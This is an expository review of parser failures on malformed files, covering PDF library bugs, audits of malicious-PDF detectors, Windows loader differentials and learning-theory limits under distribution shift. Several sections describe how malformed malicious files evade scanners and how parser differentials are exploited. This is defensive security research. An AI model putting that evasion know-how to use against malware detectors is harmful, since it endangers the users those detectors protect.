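# Can learned models handle inputs that standard pipelines cannot process? Evidence on malformed and shifted data

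## What it means when a pipeline cannot process an input

Software that searches, classifies or scans files usually works in steps. One program converts the raw file into a structured form, another takes measurements from it, and a model, now often a trained one, turns the measurements into an answer. If the first step fails, the model never runs. A model that reads the raw bytes doesn't need this step, so it always returns an answer. But its developers have usually trained it only on intact files, and it is an open question whether its answers on damaged files are useful.

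The bug report *Problem With Malformed xref* describes a PDF that Apache PDFBox, an open-source library for extracting text from PDFs, could not process. A PDF normally contains a cross-reference table, which lists the byte positions where the file's objects (pages, fonts, images and so on) begin. PDF readers typically read this table before they go far into the contents, as Allison (2022) explains in *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)*. The file came from unknown software, which had written the table on one line, without the required line endings. Other PDF readers opened it correctly, but PDFBox 2.0.4 stopped and reported an error. A search engine built on that version would have indexed none of the document's text, even though the file contained all of it. The maintainers fixed the fault in version 2.0.5.

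### Terms

A parser is a program that turns raw input into a defined structure by following the rules of a format or grammar. Image decoders count as parsers, as do disassemblers, which turn machine code into readable instructions. A pipeline is a series of steps, usually a parser, then feature extraction, then a model, in which each step needs the output of the one before. Input is well-formed if it follows the rules of its format and malformed if it breaks them, even if it still carries its meaning.

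Some formats define precisely which inputs are well-formed. In XML, a text format for structured data, a document is well-formed if it matches the grammar as a whole, meets a list of further constraints, and refers only to parts that are themselves well-formed (W3C, 2004). Windows executable files are less clearly defined. *Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) modelled how Windows XP, 7 and 10 load these files and found that the three versions differ over which files they accept. The written specification constrains the fields of a file but leaves open what a loader should do when a file breaks a constraint, so in practice "malformed" often means malformed to a particular parser. A parser differential occurs when two parsers read the same input differently, or when one accepts an input that the other rejects.

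Statisticians treat a training set as a sample from a probability distribution over possible inputs. A new input is in-distribution if it comes from that same distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability, and an OOD input may fall inside or outside the support of the training distribution. For example, if one training invoice in a hundred is handwritten, but half of the invoices the model later receives are, the distribution has shifted, but handwritten invoices are still inside the support. If a developer builds a training set by running the parser over a collection of files and discarding those it rejects, every rejected file is outside the support of the remaining data.

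Clean-only training uses only well-formed data, while corruption training adds artificially damaged examples. The difference matters because standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the training set, and that average doesn't include the model's loss on kinds of file absent from the set.

### What a parser does with a bad input

Rejection is the simplest outcome and is often deliberate. Under W3C's XML rules, a program that finds a breach of well-formedness must report a "fatal error" and stop passing on the document's contents in the normal way. Momot, Bratus and colleagues argue for the same strictness on security grounds in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, because attackers exploit programs that process invalid input when they should reject it. They examined 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library, between January 2015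 and June 2016, and attributed 11 mainly to the processing of invalid input.

WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, which sets the current rules for web pages, by contrast covers incorrect pages as well as correct ones and defines how to handle each error. For example, if the file ends in the middle of a comment, the parser treats the comment as closed. A browser may abort at the first error, but it doesn't have to. An unclosed comment is therefore fatal to an XML document but nearly harmless to a web page, and this difference has little to do with how much of the document survives.

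A parser can also crash or hang. Apache PDFBox's *Infinite loop while parsing* describes a corrupt file that sent the library into a loop. According to Apache PDFBox's *PDFBOX 3662*, version 2.0.4 raised an exception on a file that older versions had parsed correctly, apparently because of the change that had removed the loop. A failing parser may instead return an error value or a default value, according to *An Exploratory Study of Ad Hoc Parsers in Python* (2023), which concerns the small parsers that programmers write inside other code. A default value is a problem because it may be indistinguishable from a real reading in the next step.

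Sometimes a pipeline processes part of an input and loses the rest. *AdaParse* (2025), a study of text extraction from PDFs, reports that the otherwise most accurate parser had the most severe failure, the loss of an entire page.

Many parsers attempt repairs. When a cross-reference table points to the wrong places, PDFBox can fall back on a brute-force search for the objects. Apache PDFBox's *EOFException parsing PDFs with invalid xref offsets* describes files for which this search never started because the table pointed past the end of the file, causing an error in a line of code that the fallback did not cover. qpdf, a command-line PDF tool, also rebuilds broken tables, using heuristics that its developers admit do not work on all files. It returns different exit codes for files it did not process and files it processed with warnings, so a calling program can usually tell the two apart.

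Any repair involves guessing what the file's author intended. *Robustness and strict=False*, from the Python library pypdf, illustrates the difficulty with a broken line of code, `function (foo, bar):`, which might be a function definition with a garbled keyword or an assignment missing its equals sign. pypdf lets the user choose between a strict mode, which raises an exception, and a non-strict mode, which tries to process the file anyway and logs a warning.

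A pipeline's failure is hardest to notice when it accepts an input but misreads it. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith describe a flaw that a security researcher found in Apple's iOS in 2020. Several of the system's XML parsers accepted the invalid comment `<!--->`, but one treated it as the start of a comment and another as a complete comment. One parser therefore skipped text that the other read as content. Because iOS represents permissions in XML, attackers could exploit the difference.

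Allison gives a more ordinary example, a 2002 conference paper that any sighted person can read easily. A PDF may store codes for letter shapes, with a separate mapping from the codes back to characters. In Allison's own test file, the code for the H of "Hello" is an exclamation mark. The 2002 paper lacks that mapping, and pdftotext, a common extraction tool, produced text from it that Allison calls "completely useless". *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) documents the same mismatch between displayed and extracted text in current tools that supply text to language models. The page shows the intended letters, while extractors return anything from the visible text to odd characters, gaps or errors. A wrong output with no sign of failure is called a silent error, and learned models produce these too.

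### Shifted, malformed and destroyed inputs

A model can misclassify a well-formed input that the parser handles correctly if the input is unlike the training data. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier detector of malicious PDFs on two collections. The detector correctly passed 98.11% of the harmless files among held-out files from the collection used to train it. It passed 74.72% of those in a later collection, which had a wider mix of harmless files, such as bills, books and forms.

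Some malformed inputs keep their meaning. The only fault in the files described in Apache PDFBox's *Parsing fails when XRef stream object is 1 byte later* was that one object began one byte after the position stated at the end of the file. The files did not parse properly, though nothing in them was missing. Malicious files can also keep their function when malformed. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker's malformed PDF may make a parser fail while its payload still runs on the victim's machine.

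In other files, the information is missing. Some of the malicious PDFs that Liu and colleagues examined refer by number to an object that does not exist in the file. Their repair program inserts an empty object with that number so that the file parses, but nobody can deduce what the original object contained, or whether there was one. A learned model can only guess from the rest of the file and from what such objects usually contain, and more training will not help where those give no clue.

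Finding one reader, human or machine, that can recover a malformed file's meaning is enough to show that the meaning survives. It is much harder to show that the meaning is lost. *SAFE-PDF* (2018), a study of malicious JavaScript in PDFs, reports that most of the files on which extraction failed would not open in Acrobat Reader either. Many of these files may well have been unrecoverable, but Acrobat Reader is just another parser, and its failure does not prove that the content is gone.

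### Where a learned model can stand

A learned model usually runs after the parser. Hidost, a detector of malicious PDFs, uses the PDF library Poppler to list the paths through a document's tree of objects, and classifies the document by those paths. If Poppler stops early, the features are missing or incomplete, and improving the classifier doesn't fix that. A better model might handle shifted inputs well, but it would still not receive the inputs that the parser rejects.

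A model can also replace the parser. A byte-level model does so completely, since it takes the raw bytes of a file as input. Other replacements are partial. Allison ran Tesseract, a learned program that recognises letters in images, on the 2002 paper and got slightly noisy but far more reasonable text. Tesseract replaced only the text extractor, because another program still had to parse the PDF and draw the page as an image. A detector can also read a file without either a parser or a learned model. PDFrate, another detector of malicious PDFs, finds keywords with fixed search patterns, which still work when the file's structure is broken. Liu and colleagues regard the resulting features as superficial.

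The remaining place for a learned model is before the parser, where it would repair malformed input so that an ordinary parser can read it. Liu and colleagues' program, Poir, combines repair and parsing and works by fixed rules. It appends a missing bracket or closing keyword and writes "null" where a value is absent. A learned model would instead predict the missing piece. It could restore more than Poir does, but it could also invent values that the parser would accept without error.

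### Graceful degradation

Suppose an experimenter damages files by controlled amounts, for example by overwriting a set share of their bytes, and plots performance against the amount of damage. Degradation is graceful if the curve falls gradually as damage grows, instead of dropping at once to failure or to chance (the score of blind guessing). A strict parser run on a single file gives a step-shaped curve, with full output up to some amount of damage and none beyond it.

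A success curve averaged over a thousand files may slope gently even though each file went from success to failure in one jump, because some files break under light damage and others only under heavy damage. Damage also needs to be measured carefully, because parser failure is not a reliable sign of changed content. A one-byte displacement stopped PDFBox without removing any of the document's content, whereas overwriting a single digit in a price changes the content and can get past every parser.

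### What rejection does to accuracy

Let *r* be the share of inputs that the parser rejects, *a* the accuracy on the inputs that it accepts, and *b* the accuracy of whatever the system does with the rest. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*.

The system might pass the rejected inputs to a second parser or to a byte-level model. pypdf's *Exceptions, Warnings, and Log messages* includes sample code that switches to another extractor when pypdf raises an exception. The system might also abstain, meaning it declines to answer or passes the input to a person or another system. If it declines to answer all the rejected inputs, its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is 1 − *r*.

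Suppose a pipeline rejects 4% of its inputs (*r* = 0.04) and is right on 99% of the rest (*a* = 0.99). If every rejected input counts as an error, accuracy on the rejected inputs is zero (*b* = 0) and overall accuracy is 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.9504. A fallback that gets 60% of the rejected inputs right adds 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, for a total of 0.9744. But if the question has two answers, equally common among the rejected inputs, tossing a coin for each would bring the total to 0.9704, so only the remaining 0.004 reflects information the fallback got from the files.

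The same arithmetic applies to replacing the parser entirely. If a byte-level model handles every input and scores 0.6 on those the parser used to reject, it must score at least 0.965 on the others to match the original overall score of 0.9504. If it handles only the rejected inputs, performance on the others does not change.

Overall accuracy also overstates how well a system works when its failures fall mostly on the inputs that matter. Suppose the parser rejects 20% of malicious files, the detector catches 99% of the malicious files it receives, and files that fail to parse go through unflagged. The detection rate is then 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, so about one malicious file in five gets through. This can happen even if the parser rejects only 4% of all files. If a tenth of all files are malicious, the rejected malicious files make up 2% of the total, and harmless files can make up the other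 2%. Blocking everything that fails to parse would raise the detection rate to 0.992 but would also block about 2.2% of harmless files, which a mail provider might find harder to justify than the operator of a military network would.

A test set without rejected files reveals only *a*. If a researcher runs the extractor over a collection and scores the model only on the files that yield features, *r* is zero by construction and the formula reduces to *a*. Files that the parser accepted but misread remain in the test set and lower *a*. A reader cannot tell from the reported 0.99 whether the extractor discarded 4% of the collection or 40%. Which files end up in the test set also depends on the software version, since one release of PDFBox rejected a file that earlier releases had parsed. Calculating the whole system's performance requires *r*, which varies a great deal from parser to parser,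 and *b*, which researchers can measure only if they have kept the discarded files and their correct labels.

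## Audits of parsers: how and how often they fail

Researchers measure *r* by running parsers on a large collection of files and counting the failures. The result depends heavily on which files they include and what they count as a failure, so it helps to examine one failure closely before looking at any counts.

### One PDF failure, step by step

The body of a PDF is a collection of numbered objects. Object 5, for example, begins with `5 0 obj` (the zero is a version number) and ends with `endobj`, and other objects refer to it as `5 0 R`. The cross-reference table follows the body, and a trailer follows the table. The trailer gives the position of the table and the number of the root object. A parser can follow references from the root to everything else.

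Suppose object 5 holds a script, and an editing program has inserted 100 bytes above it without updating the table. The table still lists the object at byte 4,210, but it now begins at byte 4,310. The parser reads the trailer, the table and the root object, where it finds a reference to object 5. It jumps to byte 4,210, which is now in the middle of another object, and raises an exception because the characters there are not `5 0 obj`. If the calling program doesn't catch the exception, the run ends. The feature extractor then has no tree of objects to measure, so the classifier has no input, even though the complete script is still in the file.

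Liu and colleagues blame this kind of failure on the Python parsers they tested, which find objects only through the table. The usual remedy is to ignore the table and scan the whole body for objects. But a program that edits a PDF may append the new version of an object and leave the old one in place. A scan can then find two objects with the same number, and the parser needs a rule for choosing between them.

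### Seven parsers on about 65,000 files

Liu and colleagues ran six existing parsers and their own, Poir, on two collections of PDFs. The older one, Contagio, is a standard test set of about 9,000 harmless and 11,000 malicious files. The newer one has about 24,000 harmless files, which they gathered from the internet, and 21,000 malicious files from a dataset published in 2022. They checked that the two collections had no files in common. They counted an error when a malformed file made the parser stop before the end.

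They give the number of errors for each parser but not the number of files it ran on. The third column below assumes that every parser ran on every file, about 65,000 in total. They also don't separate errors on malicious files from errors on harmless ones, so the last column gives an upper limit, the failure rate if all the errors were on the 32,000 malicious files.

| Parser | Errors | Share of all files | Upper limit for malicious files |
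|---|---|---|---|
| MuPDF | 238 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| qpdf | 592 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Poppler | 632 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| pdfminer | 937 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| pdfrw | 4,640 | 7.1% | 14.5% |
| borb | 5,971 | 9.2% | 18.7% |
| Poir | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The worst existing parser fails 25 times as often as the best. Age explains part of the gap, since pdfrw's last update was in 2018, but borb was current and did worse. The three parsers with the most errors are all written in pure Python, while MuPDF, qpdf and Poppler are written in C or C++. A developer who uses borb could remove most failures by switching to MuPDF, without training a model.

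Poir's figure of zero needs more careful interpretation. Poir's developers studied malformed malicious PDFs, found three main kinds of error and wrote a repair for each. In the most common, a string runs on so long that the closing bracket and the keyword ending the object are missing, and Poir adds them. The other two are the references to absent objects and the incomplete entries described earlier. Poir also makes smaller repairs. For instance, if a compressed block of data lacks its stated length, Poir looks for the keyword that ends the block and works out the length from that. If the cross-reference table is wrong, Poir scans the body of the file.

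All of these repairs let the parser continue, and the audit measures only whether it does. A parser that wrote "null" for every object would also score zero errors. Liu and colleagues were auditing their own tool, and they report no comparison of Poir's output with a PDF reader's interpretation of the same files. The zero error count is good evidence that fixed rules can get a parser to the end of nearly any PDF in these collections, but it does not show how much of the content Poir recovered correctly.

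### The classifier built on Poir

The classifier gives some indirect evidence on that question. Poir rewrites each object as short lines, each giving the type and value of one attribute. A language model, BERT, converts each object's lines into a vector. The program then builds a graph in which the objects are nodes and the references between them are edges, and a graph neural network classifies the whole document as malicious or harmless.

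Liu and colleagues trained this network on 70% of the older collection. It was right on 99.93% of the remaining 30% and on 96.62% of the newer collection. BERT had seen both collections during its training, though without the labels, so the newer files were not entirely new to the system. When BERT was trained only on the older collection, accuracy on the newer one fell to 94.40%. Most of the added errors were false alarms on harmless files, which rose from 4.77% to 8.60% of those files. A version that replaced BERT with a general-purpose text model from OpenAI did slightly better than either, at 97.31%.

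Two earlier detectors scored 85.15% and 92.04% on the newer collection. Both use features of the type that Hidost extracts with Poppler, but Poppler recorded too few errors for Poir's repairs to explain the improvement. Even if all 632 errors fell in the newer collection, they would affect 1.4% of its files, while the gap to the weaker detector is more than 11 percentage points. Poppler may have misread other files without stopping, but nobody counted those.

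The authors removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. Feeding BERT the raw text of the objects instead of the rewritten lines lowered accuracy on the newer collection from 94.40% to 92.33%. Replacing the graph with an average over all objects lowered the best BERT version's accuracy there by only half a point. But when the authors hid malicious payloads inside harmless PDFs, the full system caught all of these files and the version without the graph caught none. They did not test the classifier with an ordinary parser in place of Poir, which would have isolated the value of the repairs.

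### What a parser misses without stopping

An older audit counted missing content as well as cases where the parser stopped. In *Extract Me If You Can*, Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how often tools that extract JavaScript from PDFs miss scripts that Adobe Reader would run. They used Reader itself as the standard of comparison. To find the function that scripts pass through in Reader, they opened PDFs with known scripts, logged the program's memory accesses, and searched the logs for the scripts' text. They then modified Reader to record whatever reached that function.

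They ran the modified Reader and several open-source tools on 163,306 PDFs collected in February 2015 from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many antivirus programs. Version 11 of Reader ran scripts from 4,704 of the files. They counted 1,443 of these as malicious because at least 15 antivirus programs flagged each one. The table gives the number of files in which each tool found no script. PDFiD only searches for keywords, and the other three are extractors.

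| Tool | Harmless files missed (of 3,261) | Malicious files missed (of 1,443) |
|---|---|---|
| libpdfjs | 6 (0.2%) | 429 (29.7%) |
| jsunpack-n | 140 (4.3%) | 11 (0.8%) |
| Origami | 80 (2.5%) | 434 (30.1%) |
| PDFiD | 377 (11.6%) | 423 (29.3%) |

Carmony and colleagues report average miss rates of 10.1% for all files with scripts and 22.47% for malicious ones. These averages match the counts only if PDFiD is included. They also obscure the most useful result, that jsunpack-n was the best tool on malicious files but the worst of the three extractors on harmless ones. Its developers seem to have written it with known evasions in mind. An audit on ordinary office documents would have ranked the extractors in nearly the reverse order.

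The choice of denominator matters just as much. libpdfjs missed scripts in 435 files, which is 0.3% of the whole collection, 9.2% of the files with scripts, and, counting only malicious files, 29.7%. The last figure is the relevant one for a malware detector.

libpdfjs is built on an old version of Poppler, and its 29.7% is far above the 2% limit for Poppler in the later audit. The files and the versions differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the definitions alone could produce a large gap. A parser that reaches the end of a file and overlooks the script has made no error by Liu and colleagues' count.

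The authors traced a sample of the failures to their causes. Some were bugs, such as typing errors in jsunpack-n's decryption code that made it crash. Others came from mistaken assumptions. A PDF that was encrypted and later saved without encryption may still contain the old encryption settings, which led two of the extractors to "decrypt" readable text into junk. libpdfjs lacked support for some newer PDF features, including a type of form that often carries scripts.

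The remaining cause was ambiguity. If a PDF has no cross-reference table, Reader and all three extractors try to rebuild the table by scanning the file. All of them also accept a common misspelling of the keyword that ends an object. But on files with both faults, Origami could not find the objects. Its developers had handled each fault separately, and a hand-written repair for one fault may depend on the absence of another. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of faults. This is probably the best practical argument for a learned repairer, but it still needs to be tested on combinations the repairer has not seen.

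Carmony and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the later study. They took PJScan, which classifies PDFs by their JavaScript, and replaced libpdfjs, the tool it uses to extract the scripts, with the modified Reader. PJScan's detection rate rose from 68% to 96%. The original rate is consistent with the table, since a detector that receives no script from about 30% of malicious files can hardly catch more than 70% of them. The learned part of PJScan was already good at judging the scripts it received, and nearly all of the system's failures began in the parser.

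Adobe Reader is a demanding standard for auditing parsers because many attackers target it, but it is only one parser, and its versions behave differently. Version 11 ran scripts from 328 files in which version 9.5 ran none, and 21 files showed the reverse. Added or removed features account for most of these differences. In two malicious files, however, the two versions seem to have interpreted the same malformed structure differently.

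### Which files break

Failures in parsing PDFs matter more because they are not random. Anantharaman, Lathrop and colleagues (2023), in *PolyDoc*, ran four PDF tools on 58,906 files from PolySwarm, a service that combines the verdicts of many malware scanners into a score. Malicious files had many more malformations than harmless ones, contrary to the hypothesis they were testing, that malicious files have few or none. Harmless files had some too, which they compare to background radiation.

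They offer two explanations. Many attacks may work only by breaking the rules of the format, or attackers may fix a file just enough for the attack to run. It is also possible that some scanners treat malformation as suspicious, which would strengthen the association in any data labelled by scanners. Whatever the reason, a parser will disproportionately reject malicious files, as the earlier worked example assumed.

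One of the four tools, Caradoc, is deliberately strict. Its developers defined a restricted version of PDF with a formal grammar, and it accepts only one compression method. It therefore rejects many files that other tools can read, so a high error count would partly reflect the ordinary PDF features its developers chose to leave out.

### Windows executables: comparing the rules themselves

Running parsers on collected files reveals only the disagreements that those files trigger. Nisi and colleagues instead directly compared the rules that parsers apply to Windows executables. A Windows executable begins with several headers, which list the program's sections and where to place them in memory. The loader, the part of Windows that starts programs, reads these headers, and parsers in reverse-engineering tools and antivirus programs try to read them too.

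The paper distinguishes structural checks from compliance checks. A structural check tests whether the file has the basic shape of the format, for example whether a header starts with the right identifying characters or whether a stated position lies inside the file. A compliance check tests whether the values are acceptable for the task. For example, a loader will refuse a well-formed file if the header specifies a different type of processor from the one the loader is running on. The boundary is blurred in practice because the specification never defines the structure formally. Loaders enforce both kinds of check strictly. Reverse-engineering tools make few compliance checks and read as much as they can, because an analyst wants to see something even when the file is broken.

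To build their models, the authors decompiled the loaders of Windows XP, 7 and 10, found every point where the code could reject a file, and traced each rejection back to the condition on the file's contents that caused it. They wrote these conditions in a small language they designed, with an average of 269 statements per model. A program then translated each model into logical formulas for a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions.

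If *A* and *B* are the conditions of two loaders, the solver looks for a file that satisfies

*A* and not *B*.

Suppose loader *A* requires a field to be between 0 and 9, while loader *B* also rules out 4, 5 and 6. The solver will return a file with one of those three values. If it finds no file that one model accepts and the other rejects, the two models accept exactly the same files, which testing on sample files could not establish.

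The method depends on accurate models, so the authors tested whether files the models accepted would run and files they rejected would fail. They generated 172 files at the edges of what the models allowed, and all of them ran on the matching version of Windows. They then took 2,543 real programs from a public software repository. The models rejected 632 of these for Windows XP, 261 for Windows 7 and 86 for Windows 10, and every rejected program failed to run on the corresponding version. Most of the failures occurred because the programs needed a newer version of Windows or a different processor.

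The comparison found five differences in compliance checks among the three loaders. For example, Windows 7 rejects a file whose preferred memory address is zero, while Windows XP and Windows 10 accept it. Windows 7 and Windows 10 each accept some files that the other rejects, so neither can serve as the stricter standard. The specification cannot serve as that standard either, because none of the three loaders checks the field it describes for the operating system version a program requires.

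The analysis tools disagreed with Windows in other ways. The antivirus program ClamAV enforced three conditions that none of the loaders enforced, one of them apparently left over from an older version of Windows. ClamAV and two other tools, yara and radare2, made the same mistake about where certain files end up in memory, so a majority vote among parsers is not a safe way to determine what the target system does.

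Nisi and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to parse these files. Whether a file is valid depends on which version of Windows loads it, and fixing bugs in a tool cannot change that. They recommend that tools let analysts choose which loader to imitate, and that Microsoft publish a formal specification or a reference loader for future versions. Their conclusion seems right for this format, but it would not apply to XML, for example, where a written specification defines which documents are well-formed and a parser that departs from it is faulty.

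These disagreements were rare in practice. Only three of the 2,543 programs met any of the conditions, and all three were files of resources with no code, which Windows loads by a different process. A twelve-day search of VirusTotal in October 2020 found 467 files that met at least one condition. VirusTotal was receiving about three million Windows executables a week, so this is fewer than one in ten thousand. However, 73% of the 467 files were flagged by at least 20 antivirus programs, and some were exactly at a threshold where ClamAV and Windows disagree, which is hard to explain as an accident.

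Security researchers had been interested in such disagreements, known as parser differentials, for some time. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) gave a formal account of the "parse tree differential attack", which exploits them.

### Should a parser tolerate errors?

If parsers disagree mainly about broken input, one remedy is for all of them to reject it. Internet engineers have argued about this for decades. Early specifications from 1980, edited by Jon Postel, include the advice to be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept, now known as the robustness principle or Postel's principle. In one version, programs should not object to "technical errors where the meaning is still clear". The reason was that different people would write the software on each end of a connection, from specifications that were bound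 to be imperfect, and the network would be of little use if every misunderstanding broke it.

Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, argue that programmers have read Postel's advice too generously. They work in language-theoretic security, which treats the set of valid inputs as a formal language and the parser as a machine that decides whether an input belongs to it. A very limited machine can decide some languages, but the most complex are undecidable, meaning that no program can classify every input correctly. A programmer who accepts such a format cannot anticipate every error, however much they test.

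Their replacement rule is "Be definite about what you accept". Under this rule, a developer writes down a grammar, generates the parser from it, and rejects any input that doesn't match. They would also keep formats simple. Fields that state the length of what follows often cause trouble, because a wrong length makes the parser misread all the data after it. They present the rule as a stricter reading of Postel, which is reasonable because his wording tolerates only errors that leave the meaning clear. They argue that whether the meaning is clear depends on what other messages the format allows, so no one can judge it from the damaged message alone.

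The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards, addressed the question in RFC 9413 (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023). *Maintaining Robust Protocols* keeps the parts of the principle that concern software defects and attacks, but objects to tolerating input that the specification never provided for. If existing programs accept a faulty message, new programs can send it without anyone noticing. Later programs then have to accept it too, and the fault eventually becomes a de facto part of the standard. The document gives the example of servers that dropped encrypted connections whenever the opening message ended in an empty field. So many of these servers were in use that client developers had to arrange their messages so that the last field was never empty.

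Thomson and Schinazi prefer fatal errors for unspecified conditions, because developers will fix a program that fails immediately. They also describe a compromise, in which the specification defines how to handle each error. For example, routers exchange messages about which routes are available, and an early rule required them to reset the whole connection after an invalid message. Many operators' routers did something milder, such as treating only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard turned this practice into precise rules. WHATWG's rules for web pages also define how to handle errors, so parsers can tolerate them and still produce the same result.

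It is less clear how much of this applies to stored files. A fatal error improves software only if it reaches someone who can change the program that caused it. When a search engine rejects a PDF from 2002, the error message goes to the search engine's operator, and the program that wrote the file may no longer exist. An archive can get the text only by tolerating the errors. Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to settings where people can update the software, and the Board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because of doubts about how widely the advice applies.

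The worst arrangement for a malware detector is a strict scanner in front of a tolerant reader, because the reader can open files that the scanner rejects. The system can block those files, but it will then also block harmless ones, as worked out earlier. Poir instead tolerates everything, which avoids the gap, but the analyst then depends on repairs that may differ from the reader's.

A byte-level model accepts every input, so it would also score zero errors on the measure used for Poir, even if its answers were random. None of these audits measured how a learned model performs on the files that a parser rejected. Liu and colleagues came closest by running their classifier on every file in the test sets, including any on which the other parsers had stopped, but they do not report its accuracy on those files separately.

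That test would take little work, because the 632 files that stopped Poppler already have labels. A researcher could give them to a byte-level model and to the classifier behind Poir. If malformed PDFs are mostly malicious, as the PolySwarm data suggest, a program that labeled every file malicious would be right about most of them, so the score to beat would be that program's accuracy rather than 50%.

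## Theory: what training data can and cannot settle about unseen inputs

Fairly definite results in learning theory show that no amount of clean training data can determine the right answers on files a parser rejects. If a model trained only on clean data does well on those files, its success must depend on some further assumption about how malformed files resemble well-formed ones.

### The parser as a selection rule

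Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, analyse samples that systematically leave out part of a population. They use a variable *s*, which is 1 if an example enters the training set and 0 if it doesn't. To make the sample representative again, they give each example *x* the weight

*w*(*x*) = Pr[*s* = 1] / Pr[*s* = 1 | *x*].

An example with half the average chance of entering the sample therefore counts double. This is a case of importance weighting, which generally weights each example *x* by *p*<sub>target</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>source</sub>(*x*). The source is the distribution the training data were drawn from, and the target is the distribution the model will be used on.

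A parser is an unusually strict selection rule, because Pr[*s* = 1 | *x*] is 1 for every file it accepts and 0 for every file it rejects. If it rejects a share *r* of all files, each accepted file gets the same weight, 1 − *r*, so applying the weights changes nothing. A rejected file would need the weight (1 − *r*)/0, which is undefined, and the training set contains no copy of the file to weight. Cortes and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that every example have some chance of selection. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example in which a dataset for predicting heart failure includes only men, so no weighting can make its sex distribution match the general population's.

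Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that whenever part of the test support lies outside the training support, the weighted training objective is lower than the true expected loss for every classifier. For a parser, the true expected loss splits as overall accuracy did earlier, into (1 − *r*)*L*<sub>acc</sub> + *rL*<sub>rej</sub>, where *L*<sub>acc</sub> and *L*<sub>rej</sub> are the average losses on accepted and rejected files. The weighted training objective contains only the first term.

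Suppose *r* is 0.04 and a model errs on 1% of accepted files and 40% of rejected ones. Its true error rate is 0.0256, while the objective is 0.0096. If its error rate on rejected files rose to 90%, the true rate would rise to 0.0456 but the objective would stay the same. Minimizing the objective therefore does not favor the model with the lower true error rate.

Fang and colleagues' remedy needs a small labelled sample from the target distribution. It picks out the examples in that sample that lie outside the training support and adds them to the training set.

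Some training collections contain a few malformed files. Suppose an older version of the parser let through 10 in a collection of 10,000, while 4% of the files in use are malformed. Weights that correct for this difference now exist, and they are 40 for each malformed file and about 0.96 for each of the others. *Mandoline* (2021), a study of model evaluation under shift, describes how a few heavily weighted examples reduce the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. The usual formula, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², gives an effective sample size of about 4,000 here, down from 10,000, and the model still has only ten malformed files to learn from.

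### Two rules that clean data cannot tell apart

Suppose a developer trains a byte-level detector on well-formed PDFs, and either of two rules might determine the true labels. Under rule *g*, a file is malicious if it contains an attack script. Rule *g*′ also counts every malformed file as malicious. The rules agree on every well-formed file and disagree on every malformed file that has no attack script.

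Any training set of well-formed files is equally probable under *g* and *g*′, so a training algorithm will produce the same model whichever rule is true. When that model classifies a malformed file without a script, "harmless" is wrong under *g*′ and "malicious" is wrong under *g*. Its error rates on such files under the two rules therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so ten million more clean files would leave the sum at 1. Unlabelled malformed files would not help either, because they carry no information about which rule is true. A single malformed file labelled "harmless" would eliminate *g*′, but not every similar rule, such as one under which only files with a broken trailer are malicious.

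The problem also arises with simple mathematical functions. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares training data from the sine function with data from a polynomial that approximates it between −π and π. If the polynomial is the degree-nine Taylor approximation, the two functions differ by less than 0.007 throughout that range, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

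*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) measures this kind of disagreement with extrapolation uncertainty. This is the worst performance, on inputs within a given distance of the training support, among all models in a class that fit the training support perfectly. It is zero on the support and grows with distance, at a rate that depends on the class. If the class contains every possible rule, the uncertainty is as high for a file one byte away from being well-formed as it is for random noise.

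### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a developer can guarantee about a classifier that learns from one distribution and then runs on another. Let *H* be the set of classifiers that the training method could produce. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *h* in *H* satisfies

ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ½*d̂*<sub>HΔH</sub> + 4√[(2*d* log(2*m*′) + log(2/δ))/*m*′] + λ,

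where ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) is the error rate on the target.

| Term | Meaning | Clean training, malformed test files |
|---|---|---|
| ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) | Error rate on the source | Usually small, and measurable on clean test files |
| ½*d̂*<sub>HΔH</sub> | Half the estimated divergence between source and target inputs | Up to 1 |
| The square-root term | Allowance for estimating the divergence from *m*′ unlabelled files of each kind | Large for flexible models |
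| λ | Lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in *H* achieves | Unknown without labelled malformed files |

For any two classifiers in *H*, the probability that they disagree on an input may differ between the source and the target. The divergence is twice the largest such gap over all pairs, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. If *H* contains two classifiers that agree on all well-formed files and disagree on all malformed ones, the gap is 1. The bound is then at least 1, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. A flexible byte-level network can probably represent such a pair, because one classifier only has to detect the malformation and reverse the other's answer.

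The true divergence is smaller if the target is the whole stream of files. When a share *r* of that stream is malformed, half the divergence is at most *r*. With *r* = 0.04 and a source error of 0.01, those two terms add up to 0.05. This is slightly higher than the 0.0496 we get without any theory by counting every rejected file as an error, as in the earlier worked example.

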